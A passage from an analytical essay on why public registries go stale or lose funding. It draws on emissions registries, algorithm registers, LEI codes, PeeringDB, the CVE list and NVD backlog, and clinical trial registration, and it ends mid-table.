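There is some evidence that the rules mattered. When the government approved the new form in July 2007, the agency expected about 150 filers, roughly a third fewer than for 2005. It was then planning to reopen within months, and Congress did not order mandatory reporting until that December, so the lower figure probably reflects the effect officials expected from the stricter form. But it was only a planning estimate, and they later reduced it to 100. The paperwork alone doesn't look prohibitive for a big company. The agency estimated 60 hours per report at $80 an hour, which comes to $4,800, not counting any new equipment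 or software. Exposure may have been a bigger deterrent, since a company that had been reporting its best projects would now have to show its other emissions too.

The 18 organisations that enrolled but hadn't filed were interested enough to sign up, so the form or the software may have put them off. The agency later admitted that the website was slow and hard to navigate. But most of the missing filers never enrolled, so even if the website stopped all 18, it would account for only about a tenth of the fall.

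Mandatory reporting could have made the voluntary registry look redundant to large emitters. The Environmental Protection Agency's new programme applied to sites emitting at least 25,000 tonnes a year, with the first reports due in March 2011. The Energy Information Administration said the two schemes did not duplicate each other, because the mandatory one covered individual sites and did not record reductions, but large emitters may not have found that distinction persuasive. However, the new law gave small emitters no reason to leave, and some large power companies, such as Tampa Electric, still filed voluntarily. If small filers left at the same rate as large ones, the mandatory programme is unlikely to explain the decline. Checking this would require comparing individual reports from before and after the change, since the totals don't separate filers by size.

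The effect of the gap is even harder to isolate. Employees who knew how to prepare the report could have changed jobs during those three-plus years, and a company that had skipped the report without consequences had less reason to start again. Companies also had little to publicize in the first round because they couldn't yet report reductions. Comparing 221 with 34 therefore probably exaggerates how many filers would have left because of the stricter rules alone.

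### What a stricter form costs

Even with those doubts, the registry illustrates a trade-off between attracting filers and getting good information from them. The loose form attracted hundreds of filers, but readers could easily mistake their reports for evidence of falling emissions. The stricter form would probably have produced better information from each filer, but companies had no duty to use it and lost nothing by staying away. It may even have reduced the supply of company-level figures, which its designers most wanted. Under the loose rules, 118 organisations gave such figures for 2005, while only 34 organisations filed anything at all in the first round under the strict rules.

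An operator that can't reward or penalize filers might do better to tighten its reporting requirements gradually. For example, the Energy Information Administration could have kept the old system open until the new one worked. It could also have displayed each filer's total emissions next to its projects, with a blank where a company refused to give a total. More than half the filers were already supplying some company-level figures, so many of them might have accepted this, though an unknown number of others would have left.

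A registry can more easily be strict when the law requires disclosure. The NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021) describes a study in which large power plants' emissions fell by more than 7% once the government required them to disclose, whereas Kim and Lyon found that the voluntary registry did not significantly affect carbon intensity.

The agency also could not calculate how much of its intended coverage it was losing. Before the relaunch, officials wrote in the Energy Information Administration's *Description of Data Collection and Survey Design* that "the concept of a response rate is not really applicable" to a voluntary survey, because it has no denominator. They repeated the statement in 2010, when the count had dropped to 34.

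Their argument was reasonable for the registry as a whole, since every household in the country was eligible. It is less convincing for electric utilities, the industry with the highest emissions. Another federal regulator already collected fuel records from those companies, and Kim and Lyon used those records to identify the ones that hadn't filed. The agency could at least have published a list of utilities with the non-filers marked, though readers would still have needed a common measure of emissions to judge what not filing meant.

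## How records go stale, and how renewal keeps them current

Entries go stale largely because usually nothing prompts anyone to update them when a fact changes a year later. The first filing is prompted by a launch, some publicity or a deadline, for example, and the person filling in the form has the facts to hand. Updating an entry also takes time and rarely brings the filer the attention that the first filing did.

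A simple model shows how quickly this matters. Suppose a fact changes at random, λ times a year on average, and someone rechecks it every T years. The chance that it is still right t years after a check is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole interval between checks gives the share of entries that are right at a typical moment:

average share correct = (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If a fact changes once a year on average (λ = 1), quarterly checks keep an average of 88% of entries right, yearly checks 63%, and checks every two years 43%. With yearly checks, the share falls to 37% just before each check. If a fact changes once a decade, yearly checks keep an average of 95% of entries right. An operator with limited staff should therefore check a product's version more often than its maker's name.

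The model assumes that changes come at a steady rate, that every check happens on time and catches every error, and that an outdated fact never becomes right again. Real changes often come in clusters, such as when a reorganisation changes half the form at once. Missed checks reduce accuracy the most. If half the filers recheck every year and the other half never return, the share correct for λ = 1 falls to about 32% within a few years.

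### Public registers of algorithms

Several governments keep registers of the software that public bodies use to make or support decisions, for example to value houses or look for fraud. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020. Amsterdam now also publishes in the Dutch national register. On 5 June 2026, Amsterdam had 69 entries there, Utrecht had 45 and The Hague had 43, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026).

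Someone seems to maintain Amsterdam's entries in the Algorithm Register. The entry for its pedestrian-counting system is marked "out of use", which suggests that a person reviewed it, and was last changed on 10 September 2025. The entry for its property valuation model has the same date, so staff may have reviewed a batch of entries that day, though a technical change to the website could also explain the shared date.

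The national register opened in late 2022. It grew from about 160 entries when Janssen (2023) studied it in *Data quality analysis for the Dutch Algorithm register* to 1,034 in July 2025 and 1,450 in June 2026. But two years after the launch, Open State's *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024) put its coverage at only 2% of the government algorithms with a significant impact on people. Ministries had supplied only 4% of the entries. Nobody has counted all such algorithms, so the 2% depends on an estimate, but even if the estimated total was five times too high, coverage was only 10%. In June 2026, dozens of municipalities, including Maastricht and Dordrecht, had joined the register without publishing anything.

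Political pressure has mostly focused on filling the register. Members of parliament tabled several motions about slow progress, and ministries promised to enter their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. The finance ministry told the Tweede Kamer it planned to finish the entries for tax and customs in 2025 and for the benefits office in 2026.

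A deadline of this kind gives officials a reason to create an entry but not to return to it. The Algorithm Register's entry *Permanent Monitor Dual Registrations (PMD) Basic Registration of Persons (BRP)* (2024) describes a weekly search for people who appear twice in the population register. In November 2025 the entry still listed the search as "in use", but nobody had edited it since October 2024, and the fields for start date and impact assessment were blank. The description may be entirely accurate, but a reader can't tell, because the date on the entry is when someone last edited it, and an official who checked it and found nothing to correct would leave no record.

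Britain's register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, shows how many records a requirement can add. The government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use it, while other public bodies were only encouraged to (*Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*). By May 2025 it had 59 records. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported that 53 of them were less than a year old.

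By April 2026 there were 125 records, and departments had met a target to publish one for every tool within the rules, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI website. But the target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, and it excluded the public bodies attached to those departments. The list of tools was nine months old by the deadline at the end of 2025. Growth has since slowed, and Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic Transparency Corpus* counted 136 records from 73 bodies in August 2026. These totals don't show how many older records departments have revisited.

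### Yearly inventories in the United States

Rules cited in the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) require American federal agencies to list their uses of AI at least once a year. In principle this keeps the lists current, because each agency has to produce a new one instead of remembering to amend the old one.

The lists have grown fast. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 uses from 56 agencies for 2025, up 105% from 1,757 for 2024. Some of the growth comes from better reporting. FedScoop found that NASA's total rose by about 2,260% to 425. That accounts for roughly a fifth of the government-wide increase, and it is hard to believe that NASA had only 18 uses of AI a year earlier. More agencies also take part. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* gives 21 for 2023 and 41 for 2025,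 on a narrower count than the official one.

Requiring yearly inventories doesn't make them complete. GAO audited the inventories of 23 civilian agencies and told 15 of them to add required information and bring their data into line with the guidance. The Justice Department described its 2025 inventory as incomplete, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*.

Slow publication also reduces the benefit of a yearly check. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported that the government released the combined list for 2025 on 14 April 2026. If agencies had described their tools as they stood at the end of December, then with λ = 1, a quarter of the facts would have been out of date on release, and an average of 47% would have been correct over the following year, instead of 63% without the delay. Agencies' own pages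 can be more current. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) first appeared on 10 February, and the agency posted a new version of the spreadsheet on 4 May, after the combined list came out.

### A registry that displays its lapsed entries

The Legal Entity Identifier, or LEI, is a 20-character code that identifies a company, fund or other organisation in financial transactions. The G20 governments endorsed the system in 2012 so that regulators could tell who was on each side of a trade. A foundation, GLEIF, oversees about 40 issuers, which compete to sell the codes and check the entries.

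A company applies to an issuer with its legal name, its address and the names of any parent companies. The issuer compares these with public sources such as the national company register, then publishes the entry under a code, with a renewal date twelve months away. To renew, the company pays again and the issuer repeats the comparison. If the company misses the date, the entry stays online under the same code but its status changes to "lapsed". A company that has closed gets the status "retired" instead, so users can distinguish it from one that hasn't confirmed its details. The EU's lobby register, by contrast, eventually removes filers who ignore its reminders, which clears stale entries from the list but hides how many there were.

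Anyone can also challenge an entry between renewals. In August 2026, issuers closed 3,990 challenges and changed the data in 2,750 of those cases, taking five days on average, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026).

The same report lists 1,195,418 lapsed codes among 3,157,150 active organisations, or 38%. The share was also 38% in GLEIF's *LEI Data Quality Report December 2025* (2026), but the number of lapsed codes has risen steadily from about 720,000 in early 2022. The renewal rate fell from almost 71% in 2019 to 61.9% in the third quarter of 2022, and GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) gives a rate of 57.1% for the second quarter of 2026.

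GLEIF nevertheless gives its records an average quality score of 99.99 out of 100. The score is based on automated checks of qualities such as completeness and consistency, and evidently doesn't penalise lapsed entries. A lapsed entry isn't necessarily wrong, and GLEIF's then head, Stephan Wolf, insisted in WatersTechnology's *Lapsed LEIs* that such codes remain valid. But the longer an entry goes unchecked, the more likely it is to be out of date. If a company changes its address once a decade on average, an address that nobody has checked for five years has a 61% chance of being right. The advantage of the LEI system is that users can see which entries have lapsed, and therefore which addresses might be wrong.

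### Why companies renew

Legal requirements explain much of why some records stay current and others lapse. The Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019) found that adoption of the identifier (LEI) had gone best where regulators required it. However, a rule that requires a company to have an LEI may not require the company to keep it current, and many rules require only one side of a trade to do so.

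In the EU, a firm that reports a new derivatives trade needs a current LEI. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, proposed checking renewal only for that firm and whoever is legally responsible for the report, so the other party's LEI can lapse. *LEI Status Requirements* (Perrott, 2025) describes similar rules in Britain, Australia and Singapore. A manufacturer may therefore need an LEI to buy a currency hedge from a bank but have no reason to renew it afterwards. In 2019, the trade publication A-Team Insight blamed this gap for many lapses.

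India's central bank links LEIs to borrowing, which a company is likely to need again. In April 2026, only 15% of LEIs belonging to active Indian organisations had lapsed, compared with 55% in Britain, 60% in the United States and 97% in China, according to *LEI renewal* (2026), an article by LEI Worldwide, which sells LEIs.

Trading rules can't be the whole explanation, because Germany and France both follow the EU's rules, yet 22% of codes had lapsed in Germany and 44% in France. The two countries may have different mixes of companies and funds, or Germany's issuers may try harder to keep customers. LEI Worldwide suggests that the United States and Britain have high lapse rates because providers there compete to issue codes and neglect renewals. That doesn't fit the United States very well, since GLEIF ranks it among the five least competitive markets.

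LEI Worldwide also says that companies hardly ever let their codes lapse on purpose. In its experience, the person who registered has usually changed jobs, and the reminders go to an inbox nobody reads. LEI Worldwide has an obvious interest in that explanation, and a company with no further use for its code might reasonably ignore the reminders. Both explanations can be true, since people are more likely to forget a task when forgetting has no consequences.

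Companies pay for the checks themselves, so the money arrives when each check is due. LEI Worldwide charges as much for a renewal as for a new code because it repeats the validation. It adds 35% for the Cayman Islands and 50% for the British Virgin Islands to cover the costs of operating and obtaining data there, according to its *Jurisdictional LEI Surcharges*. Issuers also pay GLEIF, which initially charged them $20 a year per code, according to A-Team Insight's *LEI Foundation Fixes Fees to be Paid by LOUs*. But a fee raises the cost of filing every year, so organisations that gain nothing from a current entry are the most likely to stop paying.

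### Whether daily use keeps records right

PeeringDB is a free, voluntary database in which network operators describe their networks and list where others can connect to them. Engineers use it to arrange peering, the direct exchange of traffic between two networks, and some software uses its data to configure routers. This makes PeeringDB a good test of whether regular use is enough to keep a registry accurate.

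Vegoda (2026), in *PeeringDB Shows that Automation Drives Network Interconnection Growth*, counted almost 35,000 networks in PeeringDB, about 44% of those visible on the internet, up from under 12% a decade earlier. Vegoda, who is PeeringDB's product manager, also notes that some operators refuse to peer with unlisted networks. Because these private operators require a listing, PeeringDB isn't a pure test of what a registry can achieve through use alone.

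In an early test, *peeringdb accuracy research* (Snijders, 2013) reported that 99% of PeeringDB's machine-readable data was valid. The test compared network addresses in PeeringDB with those in use on 256 routers (*traIXroute*, 2016). However, operators had volunteered the router data, and those who volunteer for an accuracy study probably keep better records than average.

Anghel, Gañán and Zhauniarovich (2026), in *PeeringDB*, found more mixed results in data from January 2025. Only 241 of 31,666 listed networks (0.8%) had identification numbers that were no longer assigned to anyone. But 29% of networks gave no type, such as internet provider or university. Of the 131 that described themselves as government networks, the researchers could confirm only 101 (77%) by hand. Some of the others were commercial companies that may have served government customers. PeeringDB has never defined its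 ten types, so many of these errors were probably there from the start, and more frequent updates wouldn't fix them.

Anghel and colleagues also compared the number of address blocks each network declared with the number visible in global routing data. For 60% of the networks that gave a figure for IPv4, the older kind of internet address, the two differed by more than 20%. Some of these differences may be deliberate rather than errors, because the form asks for a recommended maximum and a sensible engineer leaves room for growth. But a limit set several times too high gives less protection against routing mistakes.

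The two results don't establish a trend because the researchers examined different fields from Snijders, though they may be right to conclude that quality has declined over time. A more likely explanation is that facts stay accurate when people depend on them. If a router's address is wrong, the connection fails and an engineer corrects the address, but a network listed under the wrong type still works. Figures from internet exchanges, the sites where many networks connect, fit this explanation. *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025) found that every exchange in its capacity analysis had updated the relevant fields at least once a year in 2023 and 2024, although the analysis excluded 76 exchanges that gave no capacity.

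### What software can keep current

Expiry is the easiest part to automate, because a computer can change an entry's status on a set date without judging whether the entry is true. Reminders are almost as easy, but they depend on a contact address, which also goes stale. Sending them to a team or several people makes it less likely that one resignation leaves an entry without an owner.

A machine-readable feed can do more because it takes updates from whoever first learns of a change. An internet exchange knows which networks are connected to it, and since 2019 PeeringDB has been able to take that information directly from the exchange if the network agrees. The number of networks allowing this rose from about 3,300 in August 2020 to almost 8,300 in June 2026, but almost 60% of the most connected networks still don't. The largest operators often configure their equipment with software that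 reads from an internal record, and the same software can update PeeringDB.

Their method may be the most useful for other registries because filers update the entry as part of work they already have to do. A government agency could block a new version of a tool from going live until someone updates its register entry, and an AI company could do the same with the documentation it publishes for each model. Software could fill in the version number and date, but a person would still have to write what the new version is for and what might go wrong.

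Automatic correction also needs a trustworthy source to check records against. GLEIF reports that issuers could fully confirm the basic details of 88% of organisations from authoritative public sources, but only 51% of the links it records between companies and their direct parents. PeeringDB faces a similar limit with the named lists that other networks use to decide which routes to accept. According to PeeringDB's *Data Quality for Networks* (2026), its software can fill in where a list is published if the list's name is unique, but staff have to ask the network if the same name appears in more than one place.

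Outsiders can automate some of the monitoring of public records. ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes a project that saves successive versions of Australian agencies' statements about their use of AI and compares the text. The project can detect when an agency edits its statement, but not when the agency should have updated it after an internal change and didn't.

Yearly confirmation is less reliable if the filer only has to click a button. The formula assumes that each check catches every error. If an official clicks "nothing has changed" without looking, the entry gets a new date, but T is still the time since somebody last compared the entry with the facts. LEI issuers guard against this by consulting company registers. No equivalent source exists for the purpose of a benefits algorithm or its effects on claimants, so the operator of an algorithm register would have to pick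 some entries each year and ask for evidence, which requires staff.

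## How registries lose their money or their operator

Checking entries takes staff, and a registry can end up with too few if the grant or contract that pays them ends, or if the number of reports grows faster than the team that processes them. A government can also close a registry on purpose. These causes can overlap, since an agency that dislikes a registry may let its contract run out. But they call for different remedies, because extra money does little against a government that wants the registry gone.

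### How the CVE list spreads its work

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list of security flaws in software and hardware. Each flaw gets a number, such as CVE-2017-0144, so that manufacturers, their customers and the makers of security tools know they are discussing the same one. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for the list, and a non-profit called MITRE runs it.

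MITRE leaves most CVE entries for CVE Numbering Authorities to write. Many of these are software companies, and each covers a defined area, usually its own products. For example, if a researcher reports a flaw in a router to its maker, and the maker is a numbering authority, the maker assigns a number and publishes the entry, often once a fix is ready. MITRE assigns numbers mainly where no other authority covers the product. In September 2025 CISA counted more than 460 authorities.

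This lets the list's capacity grow as more companies join, and the people writing an entry usually know the product. But authorities differ in what they report, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a collection of charts on recorded flaws. The Linux kernel's developers, for instance, assign numbers to a very wide range of bug fixes, so a rise in the total may partly reflect who is reporting. Companies also describe the faults in their own products, so they have an opportunity to play them down.

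### The National Vulnerability Database

A CVE entry often lacks details that security teams need, such as how severe the flaw is or exactly which versions of a product have it. The US standards agency, NIST, adds these in a separate database, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). NIST's computers copy each new CVE entry into the NVD within about an hour, and analysts then fill in the details by hand, which they call enrichment. Hundreds of organisations write CVE entries, but a single team of contractors enriches them.

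In February 2024 that team nearly stopped work. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the stoppage to a contract that only small businesses could hold. A larger company had bought NIST's contractor in January 2021, and by July 2022 NIST's managers knew they would need a new contractor before February 2024. They did not sign a new contract until May 2024, and the new analysts were not fully trained until November.

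Money ran short at the same time. CISA had given the database nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 fiscal year, about half its funding, and did not renew the payment. The NIST official in charge was unwilling to ask for more, citing other priorities. NIST's leaders transferred extra funds more than a month after enrichment stopped.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

Once reports arrive faster than staff can process them, the backlog grows every month:

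backlog after n months = starting backlog + n × (reports received per month − reports processed per month)

An operator that receives 1,000 reports a month and processes 800 has a backlog of 2,400 after a year. If the staff take reports in order, a new one then waits three months (2,400 ÷ 800). Hiring enough people to process 1,000 a month would stop the backlog growing but would not reduce it. To clear it within another year, the staff would have to process 1,200 a month, 50% more than before. If the number of reports had instead grown by 5% each month during the first year, the backlog would have reached about 6,300.

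At the start of June 2024, the NVD had a backlog of about 13,000 flaws, which NIST had publicly promised to clear by the end of September. The inspector general calculated that meeting that deadline would have required processing about 6,200 flaws a month. Even a fully trained team doing nothing else could have managed only about 5,300, and NIST has never processed more than 5,000 in a month. By the end of 2025, the backlog exceeded 27,000.

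NIST (2026) reported that the analysts enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, counted 48,150 new entries that year, so the team still fell about 6,000 further behind.

More money would have helped, but NIST also used its analysts' time badly. It had no strategic plan for the NVD and assigned some of the analysts to other tasks. In May 2024 CISA began publishing its own enrichment of CVE entries, but NIST waited until March 2025 to use it, because the NVD's software would have made CISA's work look like NIST's. The two agencies duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times. The duplication cost NIST only about $200,000, so better coordination alone would not have cleared the backlog.

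Assigning severity scores and listing affected products took up about 80% of the processing time. By August 2025, nearly 80% of CVE participants supplied their own scores, so the case for having NIST score every flaw was already weak. NIST argued that companies might be biased about their own products and that its analysts double-checked every score, but it gave the inspectors no evidence of bias. The inspectors had pairs of their own specialists score 69 flaws independently, and the paired specialists agreed on only 8.

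The product lists are harder to give up, because NIST is the only government source for them. Companies that wanted to add a product name to NIST's dictionary had to send an email, which an analyst processed by hand. NIST is now building a tool that lets companies submit the names themselves, so outside organizations may eventually share this part of the NVD's work, as they do for the CVE list.

In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry. It now concentrates on the flaws it considers most dangerous, including those attackers are known to be using, and labels the others "lowest priority". It also moved all waiting entries from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". This removed thousands of entries from the queue without analysing them, but users can at least see which ones NIST hasn't analysed.

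Setting priorities makes sense because attackers use only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck that Cornelißen reports, but it is hard to know in advance which flaws they will use. NIST says it has always given priority to flaws that attackers are using, but the inspectors found that it had not enriched 34% of a sample of 226 such flaws within one working day, the standard they considered reasonable. Users can email NIST to request analysis of a neglected entry, but this helps only if they already suspect that the entry matters.

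NIST made the change just before the number of reports rose sharply. In February 2026, Computer Weekly reported a forecast of about 60,000 new flaws for the year, with a 10% chance of more than 118,000. Greig (2026), in *Google*, gives monthly totals that rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. VulnCheck's count for the year passed 100,000 on 13 November, and another tracker had 97,664 the next morning. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws.

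Under the old policy, the backlog would have grown by more than 5,700 entries in August alone, even if NIST's analysts had matched their best month. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, had already said that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). In August, the agency asked the public for ideas on redesigning the database (Poireault, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, 2026).

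The CVE list kept publishing throughout the surge, which is good evidence for dividing the work among many organisations but doesn't show that the entries are good. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) describes a new CISA framework that aims to make entries more accurate and to change the programme's governance and technology.

### One contract behind 460 authorities

The CVE list depended on one contract, even though hundreds of companies wrote its entries. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the list would end the next day. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025), MITRE said the website would stay up but would get no new entries after 16 April. The numbering authorities could still have described flaws but would have had no working central list to add them to.

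CISA extended the contract late that night, providing another 11 months of funding (Nextgov, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025). Speaking for CISA, Hartman said in *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* that the problem was contract administration and that the money was never in doubt. Even if that is right, a late renewal could have stopped new entries just as a budget cut would.

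The scare produced several alternatives. On 16 April a new non-profit, the CVE Foundation, announced its launch. It aims to remove a single point of failure, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025). Another alternative, a decentralised system called GCVE, lets organisations issue their own numbers. It stays compatible with the old list by adding a prefix to existing entries, so CVE-2023-40224 becomes GCVE-0-2023-40224, as CyberScoop explains. GCVE was still publishing technical standards in late July 2026 (GCVE, 2026).

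The EU's cybersecurity agency has launched its own system for identifying flaws. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* points out that the EU's vulnerability database builds on CVE numbers, so it would lose an important source if MITRE stopped issuing them. VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers to use if the CVE system failed.

By early 2026 the immediate danger had passed. The CVE Board's January minutes (2026) record an assurance of "no funding cliff in March". CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that CISA had moved the programme from money left over after other commitments to a protected line in its budget. Outsiders can't tell how strong that protection is because the contract is secret. A member of the programme's own advisory board has repeatedly asked to see it, and MITRE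 has refused.

The remaining dispute is over who should be in charge. CISA argues that private operators would have conflicts of interest and put shareholders before national security. This objection is reasonable for a company but weaker for a non-profit, which has no shareholders, although its sponsors might expect favours. The Institute for Security and Technology wants other countries to share the cost and the control. CISA itself plans to seek more diverse funding, according to The Record.

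Congress might also give the programme a firmer legal basis through a planned amendment, reported in June, that would write CISA's role into the 2027 defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). Officials warned in August that rigid rules could make the programme less able to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). They have a point. If Congress had legislated in 2024, the law might well have required NIST to keep enriching every entry.

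### How long grant-funded databases last

Scientific databases offer some of the best evidence on what happens when grants end. Most are not transparency registries, but they also need editors and servers long after launch. In *Longevity of Biological Databases* (2015), Attwood, Agit and Ellis traced 326 databases from a 1997 catalogue. Eighteen years later, 76 (23%) were still active, 47 (14%) survived only as archives, and 203 (62%) were gone.

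If databases became inactive at a steady rate, about 8% of those still active would stop each year, and half would be inactive in under nine years. The survivors tended to have long-term institutional support. This doesn't prove that the support kept them active, because institutions may choose to support the databases that scientists already use most.

Imker's *25 Years of Molecular Biology Databases* (2018) examined maintenance as well as survival. Imker tested the web addresses of 1,727 databases that a leading journal had described between 1991 and 2016, and searched the sites for the date of the last update.

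*Disappearing Repositories*, a 2023 study by Strecker, Pampel and colleagues, found a much lower rate of closure. They identified 191 closed repositories in an international directory of research data repositories, or 6.2% of those listed. The figure isn't comparable with the 62% above, because the directory included many young repositories, while Attwood and colleagues followed one group for 18 years. Repositories that closed were typically 12 years old, so a registry's first few years may be a poor guide to its prospects. Of the closed repositories, 44% had moved their data to another repository before or after closing.

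### When a government closes a registry

In 2022 President Biden ordered the creation of a national database of misconduct by federal law enforcement officers, so that agencies could check applicants' records before hiring them. The Justice Department opened it in December 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the department shut the database down. Only authorised agencies had been able to search it, so campaigners had no public copy from which to build a replacement.

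A list of weather disasters was easier to revive. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had recorded every American disaster since 1980 that caused at least $1 billion in damage, adjusted for inflation. In May 2025 it announced that it would stop updating the list. Climate Central, a non-profit research group, hired the scientist who had led the work and relaunched the list that October. It could do so because the estimates came from insurers, public agencies and other sources, without companies having to report on their own conduct.

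The Environmental Protection Agency's mandatory greenhouse gas programme would be much harder to replace. It collects yearly reports from about 8,000 large industrial sites and suppliers, which cover most American emissions. In September 2025 the agency proposed to end reporting requirements for most industries and suspend them for much of the oil and gas industry until 2034. It argued that the Clean Air Act did not require most of the reports and that ending them would save companies up to $2.4 billion. Outsiders can copy the old reports, and some states, including California, run their own mandatory programmes. But a non-profit cannot require companies in other states, such as Texas, to report future emissions.

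Legal force can make reluctant filers report, but it doesn't protect a registry from the government that operates it. How quickly a government can end a registry depends on the kind of rule that created it. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, as happened to the police database. An agency that wants to withdraw a regulation usually has to publish a proposal, consider comments and defend its decision in court. Only Congress can repeal a statute, but an agency can leave a statutory registry without staff. 1605(b) was suspended while the Act that created it was still in force.

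### Who should pay

Every source of money exposes a registry to somebody. The table compares five common ones.

| Source | Stability | Independence | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly government budget | Good until priorities change, then poor | Weak against the government of the day | The government may dislike what the registry reveals about it |
| Grants | Fixed for a few years | Fairly good during the grant | Funders often prefer new projects to maintenance |
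| Fees from filers | Good if filers need to be registered | Good if no single filer pays much | The operator loses income when it removes a filer |
| Sponsors | Varies with their profits and interest | Depends on how many there are | Sponsors may be filers or sell related services |
| Paid access | Good if readers need the data | Good | The operator earns more by restricting what the public can see |

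Filer fees suit a registry that companies need in order to trade, such as the Legal Entity Identifier system. Paid access is awkward for a registry meant to be open. TAIR, a plant genetics database, began charging for access after losing its main American government grant in 2013, but reduced the harm by making its data free after a year. A similar delay would suit a registry of past emissions better than one of newly discovered security flaws.

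Several funders are usually safer than one. If a registry's only funder has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, the registry has the same chance of losing all its funding. With four equal funders who each have that chance of leaving and decide independently, the chance of losing all of them in the same year is 0.01%, but the chance of losing at least one is 34%. The registry therefore needs savings to cover smaller, more frequent cuts. Funders in the same industry give less protection because they are likely to cut back together.

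### Preparing for a new operator

The NVD's experience suggests how large a reserve should be. NIST needed three months after the lapse to sign a new contract and nine to have a fully trained team. If $3.8 million was half the yearly budget, nine months of normal operation would cost about $5.7 million. A non-profit can save that much, but American agencies generally can't carry unspent yearly funds forward. For them, a contract that overlaps with its successor by several months would give similar protection.

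Mirrors, which are complete copies kept by other organisations, are much cheaper. CPO Magazine noted that if the money had run out, existing CVE entries would have remained available on GitHub, but no new ones would have been added. A mirror therefore preserves only the entries made before a registry stops. With a list of security flaws, defenders most urgently need the new entries.

An open licence lets another organisation reuse the data without asking permission. This matters even for plain facts, because EU law can give the maker of a database rights over the collection as a whole. The licence should also cover the form and the software, or a successor will have to rebuild them.

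A named successor also has to agree in advance to take over. The agreement can set a trigger, such as 60 days without a new entry, and cover the transfer of the web address, the contact list and the right to assign numbers. Confidential reports can't go into a public mirror, and filers may have trusted only the original operator with them. The simplest solution is to ask filers for permission to transfer their reports when they submit them, because an operator that is closing down may have no staff left to contact them all.

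## How gates and enforcement keep filers reporting

Secure funding keeps a registry online, but organisations still need a reason to file. Some of the best evidence on how to get them to file comes from clinical trials, because one American registry has operated under several rules since 2000 and researchers have measured the results under most of them.

The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, is a free website run by the US National Library of Medicine. A trial's sponsor (the company, university or agency responsible for it) describes the trial there when it starts and, in many cases, must add the results after it ends. Sponsors are more likely to publish trials that went well, so a public list of the trials that began lets readers see which ones never reported results.

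### The journal editors' rule

A 1997 law already required sponsors to register some trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the editors of *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its members would consider a trial for publication only if its sponsor had registered it before enrolling the first patient.

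De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) explained in *Update on Trials Registration* that the rule applied to trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005, and that sponsors of trials already under way had until 13 September to register them. The editors required 20 facts, including the name of the treatment, the planned number of patients and the primary outcome, the main result a trial is designed to measure. Naming that outcome in advance makes it harder for researchers to measure several outcomes and report whichever looks best.

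Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted entries before and after the deadline. Between 20 May and 11 October, entries rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714, and the number of organisations filing almost tripled, from 667 to 1,969. Experimental trials registered by universities, foundations and similar bodies rose from 273 to 4,825.

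Pressure also came from the public, which was angry about undisclosed safety problems with drugs such as Vioxx, and from Congress, which was considering a broader law. But registrations spiked in the weeks around 13 September, the journals' deadline. The number of trials that companies registered even though the 1997 law did not cover them also rose, from 77 to 1,348.

Some of the increase was a one-off rush to register old trials. Japan's main academic registry had a similar peak of 112 registrations in September 2005, then received fewer than 40 a month until mid-2008, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*. More of the increase lasted in the United States. ClinicalTrials.gov gained an average of about 50 trials a week in its first five years and about 460 a week during the rush. *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007) reported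 that it was still gaining more than 200 a week in April 2007. Unlike the one-off deadlines for the Dutch algorithm register, the journals' rule applied to every new trial.

### What companies wrote in the boxes

The 1997 law required sponsors to name the treatment but didn't say how informative the name had to be. Four large drug companies entered phrases such as "investigational drug", while the other companies all gave a specific name or serial number. The table shows how many of the four companies' entries were uninformative before and after the editors' deadline, according to Zarin and colleagues.

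| Company | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
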